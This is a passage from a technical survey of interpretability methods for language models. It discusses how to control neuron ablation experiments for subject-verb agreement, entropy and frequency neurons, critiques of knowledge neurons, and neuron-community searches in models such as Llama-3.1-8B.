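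Removing any one of the five neurons that oppose the correct verb raised the margin by 2.7% to 7.0%, and removing all five raised it by 24.7%. In the pruning step, the neurons that were kept had a larger effect than the three that were dropped. Both tests used prepositional-phrase sentences, so they don't show whether the individual effects carry over to other structures.

Testing each of the 18 neurons for necessity and sufficiency on all five main sets of sentences would fill in the missing measurements. This would take about three to six minutes on a single graphics processor, at one or two seconds per evaluation. Because other components can compensate for a missing neuron, it would be worth testing each one both on its own and by leaving it out when the rest of the circuit is ablated or swapped. The results should also include the effect on each noun separately, since an average could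 hide that a neuron works for "guards" and "doctors" but not for "walls".

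## Control ablations and tests on other behaviours

In the first invented table, removing one neuron disturbed many predictions at once. Tests on new nouns and sentence structures can't detect this broad effect, but researchers can detect it by comparing the neuron's ablation with ablations of other components and by measuring which other behaviours it damages.

### What to compare an ablation with

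Suppose that ablating 100 neurons lowers accuracy on agreement by 6 percentage points. The simplest control ablates 100 randomly chosen neurons instead. If accuracy then falls by 5 points, most of the original drop comes from removing 100 neurons, regardless of which ones. If it falls by 0.1 points, something about the selected neurons must explain the difference, but it need not involve grammatical number. The selected neurons may be more active, have stronger outputs, or be in layers where any disturbance lowers accuracy more.

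Random neurons are a weak baseline because many of them do very little on the test prompts. The average change that an ablation makes to the residual stream is

size = average over prompts x of |a(x) − v| × ‖w‖

where a(x) is the neuron's activity on prompt x, v is the replacement value, and ‖w‖ is the length of the direction that the neuron adds to the stream. Suppose that ablating a selected neuron changes its activity by 2 on every prompt and that its direction has length 1.5, so the size is 3. A random neuron might be active on one prompt in 20, where the ablation changes its activity by 1, and have a direction of length 1. Its size is 0.05. The selected neuron changes the stream 60 times as much, so the random neuron would look harmless beside it even if neither carried number.

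A fairer control uses neurons from the same layers that are active about as often on the test prompts and whose removal changes the residual stream about as much. Frequency needs a separate check because a small change on every prompt can have the same average size as a large change on a few, and perhaps only the large change is enough to alter an answer.

| Control | Alternative explanation it removes |
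|---|---|
| Random components, same number | Removing that many components of any kind does the damage |
| Random components from the same layers | Any disturbance in those layers does the damage |
| Components active equally often on the test prompts | The random components seemed harmless only because they were inactive |
| Components whose removal changes the stream equally much | Any change of that size does the damage |
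| The same search with shuffled condition labels | The search picks the same conspicuous components whatever the labels |
| The same analysis in a model with random weights | The architecture, prompts or method produces the pattern without any learning |

The number of control sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. If k out of n control sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, the probability that an ordinary set would do that much damage is about (k + 1)/(n + 1). The lowest possible value is 1/5 with four control sets and 1/100 with 99.

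None of these controls would show that the "dog" neuron's effect is specific to that word. Ablating it could easily do more damage on "The dog" than ablating any of the matched neurons, so tests on new words are still needed alongside these comparisons.

### Seven models and 67 grammatical phenomena

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* applies several of these controls to seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. It uses BLiMP, which has 1,000 automatically generated sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". A "unit" in this study is one of the numbers in the residual stream after a given layer.

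For each phenomenon, the researchers recorded how strongly every unit responded at the last token, scored how reliably this differed between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and kept the top 1% of units. When they ran this selection separately on two random halves of the sentence pairs, the two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

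Such high overlap could arise if a few units varied so much that they reached the top of every list. To check this, the researchers took only grammatical sentences, arbitrarily labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and repeated the search. The overlap fell to 1.03%, which rules out that explanation.

However, shuffling the labels removes every consistent difference between the two groups of sentences, not just the grammatical one. A unit that responds to any unexpected word could therefore appear on both real lists and on neither shuffled list. To address this, the study includes another control that uses pairs of grammatical sentences differing in one noun or verb. The units found with these pairs had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. The table compares this with the overlap between grammatical phenomena.

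| Type of agreement | Overlap within the type | With other types of agreement | With other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("those horses") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the girls … themselves") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Different types of agreement clearly share more units with one another than with other grammatical phenomena. But agreement units also overlap more with the units for replaced words than with those for other grammatical phenomena, so some of them may respond to surprising words in general. This comparison is rough because the replaced-word pairs mix sentences from all 67 phenomena.

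The overlap between random halves is also weaker evidence of generality than it seems, because BLiMP's generated sentences follow fixed patterns, so both halves contain the same structures and much of the same vocabulary. The researchers repeated the search for subject-verb agreement on three other collections of sentences. These lists shared, on average, about 6% to 18% of their units with the BLiMP lists, which is above chance but far below the overlap between halves.

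The lowest overlap, about 6%, was between the units found with BLiMP and those found with the natural sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected. Two halves of that collection shared nearly 60% of their units. BLiMP's subject-verb units overlap just as much, about 6%, with its units for phenomena other than agreement. Natural sentences might lower the overlap for reasons unrelated to grammar, because the search uses only the last token, which may come long after the verb. Ablating the BLiMP units and measuring accuracy on the natural sentences would be a more direct test.

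The study also covers other languages. In Gemma, the only model in this comparison, the list of agreement units for English overlapped by 10% with the list for Russian and by 2% with the list for Chinese. Across 57 languages, grammatically similar languages shared more subject-verb units (a rank correlation of 0.46).

### How much damage random units do

To test whether the units matter for the model's judgements, the researchers selected them on one half of the pairs, set them to 0, and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points when a random 1% of units were set to 0.

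The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma, 12.72 in Mistral, between 3.92 and 5.54 in four other models, and 0.76 in DeepSeek. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would be 3.9. The phenomena with the most consistent lists of units didn't show significantly larger effects, so finding the same units twice is not evidence that the model relies on them.

The choice of how many units to ablate, and how, also changes the comparison with random units.

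| Units ablated | Drop, selected units | Drop, random units | Random drop as a share of selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 18% |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 22% |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 84% |
| 1%, set to the mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 74% |

Ablating the selected units causes the largest drop, 15 points, when the set contains 5% of units, but ablating random units then causes nearly as large a drop. Reporting only the 15-point drop would make the weakest result look like the strongest. Selected units do about as much damage under mean ablation as under zero ablation, but random units do over three times as much under mean ablation as under zero ablation. Most of this increase probably comes from GPT-2 and Gemma, because the two methods insert nearly the same value in the other five models.

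In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small 12-layer models, each on English and one of 15 other languages, then used BLiMP to select the top 5% of units for English grammar. Setting the selected residual-stream units to 0 lowered accuracy, but doing the same to random residual-stream units lowered it by practically the same amount. When they instead ablated neurons inside the attention and MLP layers, accuracy fell by about 3 points for the selected neurons and less than 1 for random ones.

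This difference makes sense because a residual-stream unit holds the sum of contributions from all earlier layers. Setting it to 0 removes a small part of many computations at once, whereas an MLP neuron's activity is the result of a single computation.

Issam and colleagues also put a translation of each test sentence before it. Most of the neurons that responded to grammar were then in the last layers. Ablating the selected residual-stream units now lowered the score by nearly 5 points, but ablating random units also did more harm than before. The researchers suggest that when damage is near the output, no later layers are left to compensate for it.

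If the effect of ablating a unit depends on its layer, a comparison between late agreement units and random units from the whole model will partly measure the effect of layer. This could affect the 7.61-point result. In the same study, the units for subject-verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers when attention and MLP outputs were searched separately, but the control is described only as a random 1% of units.

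### Controls from the same layers

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) compared "hallucination neurons" with random neurons from the same layers. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from neuron activity whether a model would answer a question correctly, with a penalty that made the classifier use very few neurons. In one experiment with a Gemma model, the classifier chose 9 of about 348,000 neurons.

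Setting these nine neurons to 0 lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop. In a medical version of the model, ablating the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while ablating random neurons raised it to 50.4%. Ablating random neurons can therefore change accuracy by more than ablating the selected ones did.

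Cavus and colleagues conclude that ablating the selected neurons has a significant effect that ablating random ones doesn't reproduce. But their significance test compares the ablated model with the intact one. Testing the claim would require comparing the selected neurons with many random sets.

Their other checks give stronger reason to doubt that the signal is located only in these neurons. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty favours one more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced different sets, whose average overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) was between 0.45 and 0.69.

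The researchers propose that future studies also use control neurons whose activity correlates with that of the selected ones. This would test whether the selected neurons are special among neurons with similar activity, but it shouldn't replace the other controls. If ten neurons all carry grammatical number and one is selected, ablating any of the other nine will do about as much damage as ablating that one. The comparison would then show no difference, even though all ten belong to the mechanism.

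### What an untrained model can show

A model with random weights has no reliable preference for "is" after "The key", so removing parts of the model can't destroy that preference. Consistent with this, Finlayson and colleagues found only tiny effects in such models. Random-weight models are therefore a poor baseline for the size of an ablation effect, but they can be used to check whether a pattern in the location or overlap of components exists before training.

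Issam and colleagues found that English grammar neurons in different bilingual models overlapped, but models that start from the same random weights might share neurons for that reason alone. They therefore ran the same search on untrained copies and statistically removed the overlap found there. Among models that had begun learning English late, those with grammatically similar first languages still shared more neurons. Among models trained on both languages from the start, this relationship was not significant without a translation before the sentence.

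### Selectivity and double dissociation

Matched controls show that a set of neurons matters more for agreement than comparable neurons do, but not whether it matters only for agreement. To measure this selectivity, researchers ablate the same neurons and test other behaviours.

An ablation with a general effect can still lower accuracy more on one task than on another if the first task is easier to disrupt. Suppose that ablating set A lowers accuracy by 20 points on agreement and by 1 point on capital cities. If the ablation lowers every margin by 1, and a fifth of the agreement margins but almost none of the capital-city margins are below 1, the same general disturbance would produce both results.

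The case for A is stronger if another set has the opposite effect. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

| Neurons ablated | Accuracy on agreement | Accuracy on capital cities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| Set A | 75% | 89% |
| Set B | 94% | 68% |

A and B must differ in kind to produce the results in this table. A does more harm to agreement and B does more harm to capital cities. If they differed only in how much general damage they did, each would have to be stronger than the other.

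The study of 67 phenomena doesn't include such a test, since its ablations measure accuracy only on the phenomenon used to select the units. Based on its overlap figures, a good test would be to ablate the units for subject-verb agreement and measure accuracy on questions such as "Who did the boy see?", then ablate the units for questions and measure accuracy on agreement.

A double dissociation still doesn't reveal what either set does, and a study of a computer chip shows how misleading it can be.

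### Transistors for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the researchers could check their results against how it actually works. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn by holding it permanently on, then checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall could still draw their first frame.

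Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were each necessary for two games and 186 for just one, while about 1,565 had no effect. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and one that only Space Invaders needs form a perfect double dissociation, with no noise and no need for held-out data. Jonas and Kording still call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and a game depends on a transistor if it happens to use that function before the first frame.

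The result is misleading because the games differ in many ways at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum. For language models, this is a reason to choose comparison tasks that closely resemble agreement. A task about capital cities differs from agreement in vocabulary, sentence structure and the knowledge required, so a neuron that helps predict any verb would appear selective for agreement. A better test would measure the preference for "is" over "was" after the same subjects, because it keeps the prompt and the part of speech but replaces number with tense.

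The opposite mistake is to dismiss a component as irrelevant to agreement because other behaviours need it too. Some of the 1,560 transistors that all the games need are an essential part of how Donkey Kong works, even though they reveal nothing specific about the game.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons affect nearly every prediction in a way researchers can describe exactly. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which make the model more or less confident but rarely change its top prediction.

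Before the prediction, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the final vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so a longer vector shrinks more. A matrix then converts the result into logits. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. They lengthen the vector without favouring any token, so the normalisation shrinks its components in the other directions more, which brings the logits closer together.

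To confirm this, the researchers mean-ablated six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons from the last layer, once normally and once with the normalisation scale held fixed. Holding the scale fixed removed a substantial part of the effect of ablating the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

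Such a neuron could be mistaken for an agreement neuron. Suppose that on "The key" everything else in the stream adds up to a vector of length 12, and the entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. The total length is √(12² + 5²) = 13. If the neuron's average contribution has length 9, mean ablation increases the total length to √(12² + 9²) = 15. Every difference between logits then shrinks to 13/15 of its former size, so an agreement margin of 3 falls to 2.6.

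The same thing happens with "The keys" and any other noun. The neuron passes every test on new words and structures, although it carries no information about number. Measuring log probability instead of probability doesn't help, because the ablation also changes the ratio between the probabilities of "is" and "are". Zero ablation has the opposite effect, reducing the length to 12 and raising the margin to 3.25.

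Several checks would expose this neuron:

- If it is equally active on "The key" and "The keys", a paired swap has no effect.
- The model still prefers the same verb, so accuracy doesn't change.
- The margin between "Paris" and "Rome" after a prompt about France also shrinks by 13%.
- The effect disappears when the normalisation scale is held fixed.

Losses on other behaviours are easier to compare when reported as a share of the original margin. If ablating a neuron reduces one behaviour's margin of 3 by 0.4 and another's margin of 0.6 by 0.08, both lose about 13%, but the absolute losses would make the neuron look selective for the first behaviour.

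Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency in text. If "is" is twice as common as "are", such a neuron might add 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.2, to the preference for "is" after any subject. Like neuron B in the toy model, it would look like an agreement neuron only in a test limited to singular subjects.

### Two neurons for "this" and "these"

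Looking at other words in the model's output can also reveal what a neuron does. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a method that earlier researchers used to find "knowledge neurons", small groups of MLP neurons that supposedly store facts such as the capital of Canada. They applied it to agreement between determiners and nouns in BERT, a model that fills in blanks.

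The method raises a neuron's activity from 0 to its normal value and adds up how strongly the probability of the right word responds along the way. It found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared in the results for every plural determiner-noun pair and for no singular pair.

When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to 0, plural words such as "several" and "both" became less likely before plural nouns, and most singular words became more likely. The effect extends well beyond the four determiners used in the search. But "scattered" also became less likely. It occurs more often with plural nouns, although phrases like "scattered rioting" are also grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

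The result counts against the claim that the neuron only enforces determiner agreement, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that the neuron carries grammatical number. A model that fills in the blank before "horses" should use the noun's plural form both to rule out "this" and to make "scattered" more likely. A neuron that carried number for both purposes would produce the same result.

Suppressing the neurons also had little effect on the model's choices. Accuracy on determiner agreement fell from 100% to 94.8% in the most affected test, and by 2 to 3 points in three others. Backup components could have partly compensated for the suppressed neurons, so the small drops don't show that the neurons are unimportant.

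Niu and colleagues also tried editing the weights of GPT-2 XL to make it write "is" instead of "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". In their example, the edit changed the verb after "the authors" but not after "the pilots". So an intervention can reverse agreement for one subject without altering whatever handles agreement for others.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the method to 20 factual prompts, in a layer with 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons were each among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". If the top neurons stored individual facts, they should have differed from prompt to prompt. Setting the top 20 to 0 also raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points on average. The study concludes that these neurons direct the model towards common function words such as "the", and that the method wrongly treats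 a neuron's influence on the output as evidence that it stores a fact.

The rise in probability is surprising because Niu and colleagues define a single neuron's score as the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to 0. Interactions among the 20 neurons or differences in how the scores were calculated could explain the reversal. The repeated neurons are easier to interpret, and they suggest a simple control for agreement studies: run the same search on unrelated prompts and see which neurons recur. The determiner neurons passed a narrow version of this test, since neither appeared in the results for the opposite number, but a search on factual prompts would be a stricter test.

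## Neurons that matter on few inputs, alone and in groups

In the tests so far, researchers start with agreement and look for neurons that affect it. They can also start with a neuron and look for the inputs on which it matters. This quickly exposes a narrow neuron such as the "dog" detector. But a narrow neuron may be one of many that together produce a general ability, in which case being narrow doesn't rule it out as part of the mechanism.

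### Precision and recall of a neuron's effect

Suppose that a neuron "matters" on a prompt if ablating it changes the model's prediction by more than some threshold. Two fractions describe how the neuron relates to a behaviour:

precision = (prompts that show the behaviour and on which the neuron matters) / (prompts on which the neuron matters)

recall = (prompts that show the behaviour and on which the neuron matters) / (prompts that show the behaviour)

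In an invented sample of 1,000 prompts from ordinary text, 200 stop just before a verb that has to agree with its subject.

| Neuron | Prompts where it matters | Agreement prompts among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects "dog" | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2% |
| Carries the subject's number | 180 | 150 | 83% | 75% |
| Disturbs many predictions | 900 | 190 | 21% | 95% |

The "dog" neuron matters on four prompts that end in "the dog" and on six others, such as one that continues with "food". The number neuron also matters on 30 prompts without a verb to choose, perhaps because those prompts need "itself" or "themselves". The neuron in the bottom row has a precision barely above the 20% a neuron would get if it mattered on prompts picked at random.

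The sample has to include prompts that don't involve agreement, because on the 200 agreement prompts alone, all three neurons would have a precision of 100%. High precision doesn't make a neuron general. For example, a "dog" neuron that mattered only when "dog" was the subject would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 2%.

Recall can be misleadingly low because it depends on the threshold and on the rest of the model. If other components compensate for the loss of the number neuron on half of the prompts, its measured recall drops even though it carries the same information.

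### Why a neuron's strongest examples can mislead

Measuring precision and recall requires an ablation on every prompt. A common shortcut is to collect the sentences that activate a neuron most and describe what they share.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron can appear to respond to different patterns in different collections of text. They used "neuron" to mean a single number in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that begin with a date, and in novels, to sentences in which someone takes out an object. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

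Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions in the same space, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so a new collection supplies a different group of similar sentences. If a neuron's top ten sentences all mention several animals, the neuron might respond to plurals, to animals or to something else that these sentences share. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every such interpretation on several collections.

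Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested written explanations directly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 of the best-scoring explanations from Steven Bills and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the words and phrases that its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of those that the neuron responded to. (Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall because they treat the explanation as a prediction of the neuron's activity. The definitions above would reverse these names.) For instance, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

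These explanations had scored well because the original test used only ten pieces of text per neuron, five that activated it most and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that five random texts will reveal the mistake is about 0.05%.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the output as the explanations imply. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its value with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as rarely as random neurons did. Neurons whose activity tracked the relevant words changed it much more often, but only when the researchers swapped hundreds of them together. They found no task in which swapping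 a single neuron was enough. When an effect depends on hundreds of neurons, failing to change the answer by swapping one is weak evidence that the neuron isn't involved.

Descriptions of groups can be just as unreliable. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activity as many rarely active features. None of the groups they extracted from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, so for facts about countries they identified each group by ablating it and seeing how the model's answer changed.

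### Searching ten million prompts for groups of neurons

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons without deciding in advance which behaviours to look for. The method has four steps.

**Attribution.** For each of ten million prompts, they scored the MLP neurons at the last position by

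score = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂h|

where h is the neuron's activity and p(ŷ) is the probability of the word that the model considers most likely. The derivative measures how quickly the log probability changes with h, so the product roughly estimates the effect of setting the neuron to 0. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

The co-occurrence graph connects two neurons if both made the list for the same prompt much more often than chance would predict. If two neurons each make the list for 10,000 of the ten million prompts, they would coincide on about 10 prompts by chance, so 100 coincidences would be strong evidence of a link. If each makes the list for a million prompts, they would coincide on about 100,000 by chance, and 100 more would not be evidence of a link.

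Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden community detection algorithm to divide the graph into "communities", groups of neurons with unusually strong connections to one another. They ran it at six resolutions, because finer ones give smaller groups, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, each of which made the list for more than 20% of prompts.

**Causal tests.** On another ten million prompts, they set neurons to 0 and measured how far the model's prediction moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

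D = sum over words w of p(w) × ln(p(w)/q(w))

Here p(w) is the normal probability that w comes next, and q(w) is its probability after the ablation. D is 0 if nothing changes. If a word's normal probability is 100%, a divergence of 0.2 means that the ablation has lowered it to 82%, and 0.7 means that it has lowered it to 50%. A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers.

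| Test | MLP neurons set to 0 in those layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The layer test matters because any group of neurons would look sufficient on a prompt for which the model doesn't need these layers. Even a group that passes is sufficient only together with the attention heads and the MLPs in all other layers, which remain active.

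### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One group of neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". The full group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in "an". This precision figure is limited to prompts where at least one neuron in the group was among the top five in its layer, because the researchers tested the group only on those prompts.

To examine recall, they sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. They tested six of the group's neurons, in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. Those layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, including four that are always on. Before any ablation, the model's most likely next word had an average probability of 0.57.

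| Neurons set to 0 in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the favourite word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ablating six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. This is a weak control, since random neurons may be inactive after "an", but the result in the bottom row doesn't depend on it. On a typical prompt, ten neurons account for nearly all of the effect of the full 86,016. Removing the six alone hurts the prediction more than removing them along with almost everything else in their layers, so some of the remaining neurons probably make the prediction worse once the six are gone.

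The medians imply that at least half of the prompts meet the necessity threshold and at least half, not necessarily the same ones, meet the sufficiency threshold. They don't give an exact recall. The prompts that miss a threshold include common expressions such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" without the group.

These neurons are as narrow as the "dog" neuron because they matter only after one particular word. Their recall is high only because the behaviour also concerns a single word, and it would be tiny if the claim were that they handle English grammar. Researchers therefore need to define the behaviour before they measure recall. Otherwise, they can make any neuron look general by describing the behaviour narrowly enough.

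Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts, setting all the other MLP neurons in the six layers to 0 except the always-on ones.

| Members kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
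| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect by itself, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. The researchers call this "redundant voting". The other five neurons are already enough, so no dormant backup has to switch on. A search that ablated one neuron at a time would probably miss all six.

Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies a name from earlier in the prompt, removing one particular neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

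### How much of the model the groups explain

Two other groups affect how the model handles grammatical number. One has nine neurons and determines whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there". Without it, the model continues "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is". The other has nine neurons in the first seven layers and detects the plural ending "-s". After "Finally, some NGOs", the model normally favours "are", but without the group it favours "leaders", as if the text had read "some NGO".

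Shilov and colleagues found a group that passes all three tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of the held-out prompts. For 8.7%, a single group passes in a set of at least four layers, and for 3.3%, in a set of at least twelve. These explanations are partial because each group accounts only for what certain layers contribute to the prediction.

Some groups would pass by chance. In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers swapped neurons between groups within each layer, which kept each group's size and layers the same but changed its members. The shuffled groups still explained about 3% of prompts, compared with about 10% for the real ones, so roughly seven percentage points depend on which neurons are grouped together.

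A language model sorted the groups found at one resolution by function. Grammar accounted for only 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts that any group explained. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42.3% of the groups and 31.3% of those prompts. The labels are only a rough guide, for the reasons Huang and colleagues found.

Almost 90% of prompts remain unexplained. Some predictions may depend on too many neurons for any small group to account for them. For others, a small group may exist that the search did not find, because the data contained too few relevant prompts, the scores did not identify its members, or the algorithm assigned a shared neuron to a different group.

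For agreement, the method's most serious limitation is that it examines only the last position in the prompt. In "The keys to the cabinet", it can find neurons that act at "cabinet" but not those that act at "keys". Ten of the 18 neurons in pythia-1b's agreement circuit act at the subject, so this kind of search would miss them whenever other words follow the subject.

### An ability made of narrow neurons

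Suppose a model has 500 neurons, each of which supplies the right verb form for one noun. On a test with all 500 nouns, each neuron has a recall of 0.2%. Each also fails the test on new words, and a ranking by average effect would put them all near the bottom. But ablating all 500 would destroy agreement for every noun. Together, these neurons are the model's only mechanism for agreement, so it would be wrong to dismiss them one by one as spurious.

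Arithmetic may depend partly on groups of neurons that each matter on few inputs. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and promote the answers that fit it. The study classifies one neuron in layer 30 as responding to results from 4 to 6, and the number tokens it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05". Only 18 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 have a result in that range. If the neuron matters only on those 18, its recall over all 10,000 sums is 0.18%, but it may well be part of how the model adds.

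Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a much more general mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of counting around a circle of twelve. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits ordinary decimal addition, rather than every 12. A feature with a period of 2 separates even results from odd ones, so it can be useful for any sum.

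Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, which the model reuses for plain sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. Shilov and colleagues used these neurons to check their attribution scores. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 for plain addition, 20 of the 26 that apply to hours, 13 of the 16 for months and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. The shorter lists for hours, months and weekdays suggest that the tasks share much of the mechanism but don't all use every neuron.

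The two accounts of arithmetic are compatible. A model could add with a small shared set of neurons in its middle layers, then use many narrow neurons near the output to turn the sum into a particular token. The labels "general" and "a collection of special cases" would then each describe only one stage of its arithmetic. For subject-verb agreement, the order could be reversed, with narrow neurons recognising particular nouns and shared neurons then carrying their grammatical number to the verb.

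Judging neurons as a group creates a new problem, because a group can reach 100% recall if it includes enough narrow neurons. If a group was assembled using 500 nouns, covering those nouns is not evidence that it will cover others.

### Circuits that change from prompt to prompt

If an ability consists of narrow neurons, different prompts should depend on different neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on six tasks, including addition and the task with names, in five models. For each prompt, it listed the 10% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. The neurons listed for at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of about 4% of a prompt's list. When the study used whole attention heads and MLP layers instead of neurons, the share was 78% or 89%, depending on the attribution method.

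The neurons were much more specific to their task than heads and MLP layers were, though. With one of the two methods, ablating a task's own recurring neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's. For heads and MLP layers, the difference was 0.7 points. Circuits of heads and MLP layers recur from prompt to prompt largely because every task needs the same components.

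The 4% is compatible with a shared mechanism because the lists are very long. The models have between 229,000 and 350,000 MLP neurons, and each prompt's list contains 23,000 to 35,000 of them, so 4% is about a thousand neurons. A shared mechanism of 100 neurons could appear in full on every list and make up less than half a percent of each.

Ablating the neurons that recurred on at least half of the prompts lowered accuracy by about 51 points more than ablating a random control set. With a stricter cut-off of 85%, the difference was only 5 to 19 points. Much of the ability in these tasks therefore seems to depend on neurons used on many prompts but not on many others.

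*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* extracted circuits one prompt at a time for agreement, which was not one of the six tasks. It found that agreement circuits in GPT-2 small depend on the sentence template. The researchers extracted one circuit from a prompt to promote plural verbs, but it promoted singular verbs on another prompt. The paper argues that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. One failed transfer doesn't establish that, and the pythia-1b circuit carried over to several new structures. But the failure shows that an intervention can have the opposite effect on an untested sentence.

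The same component can do different things on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traced the signals that attention heads receive in the task with names. The circuits for individual prompts formed distinct clusters, and in each cluster the heads received systematically different signals, which correspond to different ways of identifying the right name. The model reused the same heads across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. Finding the same head in two agreement circuits therefore doesn't show that it carries the same information in both.

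### Agreement circuits of about a hundred neurons

For agreement, there is good evidence that a small set of neurons can serve many prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied four sentence structures in Llama 3.1 8B, including "The secretaries near the cars" and two kinds of relative clause. For each structure, they scored neurons on 300 minimal pairs, kept those with the highest scores, and tested them on 40 further pairs. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

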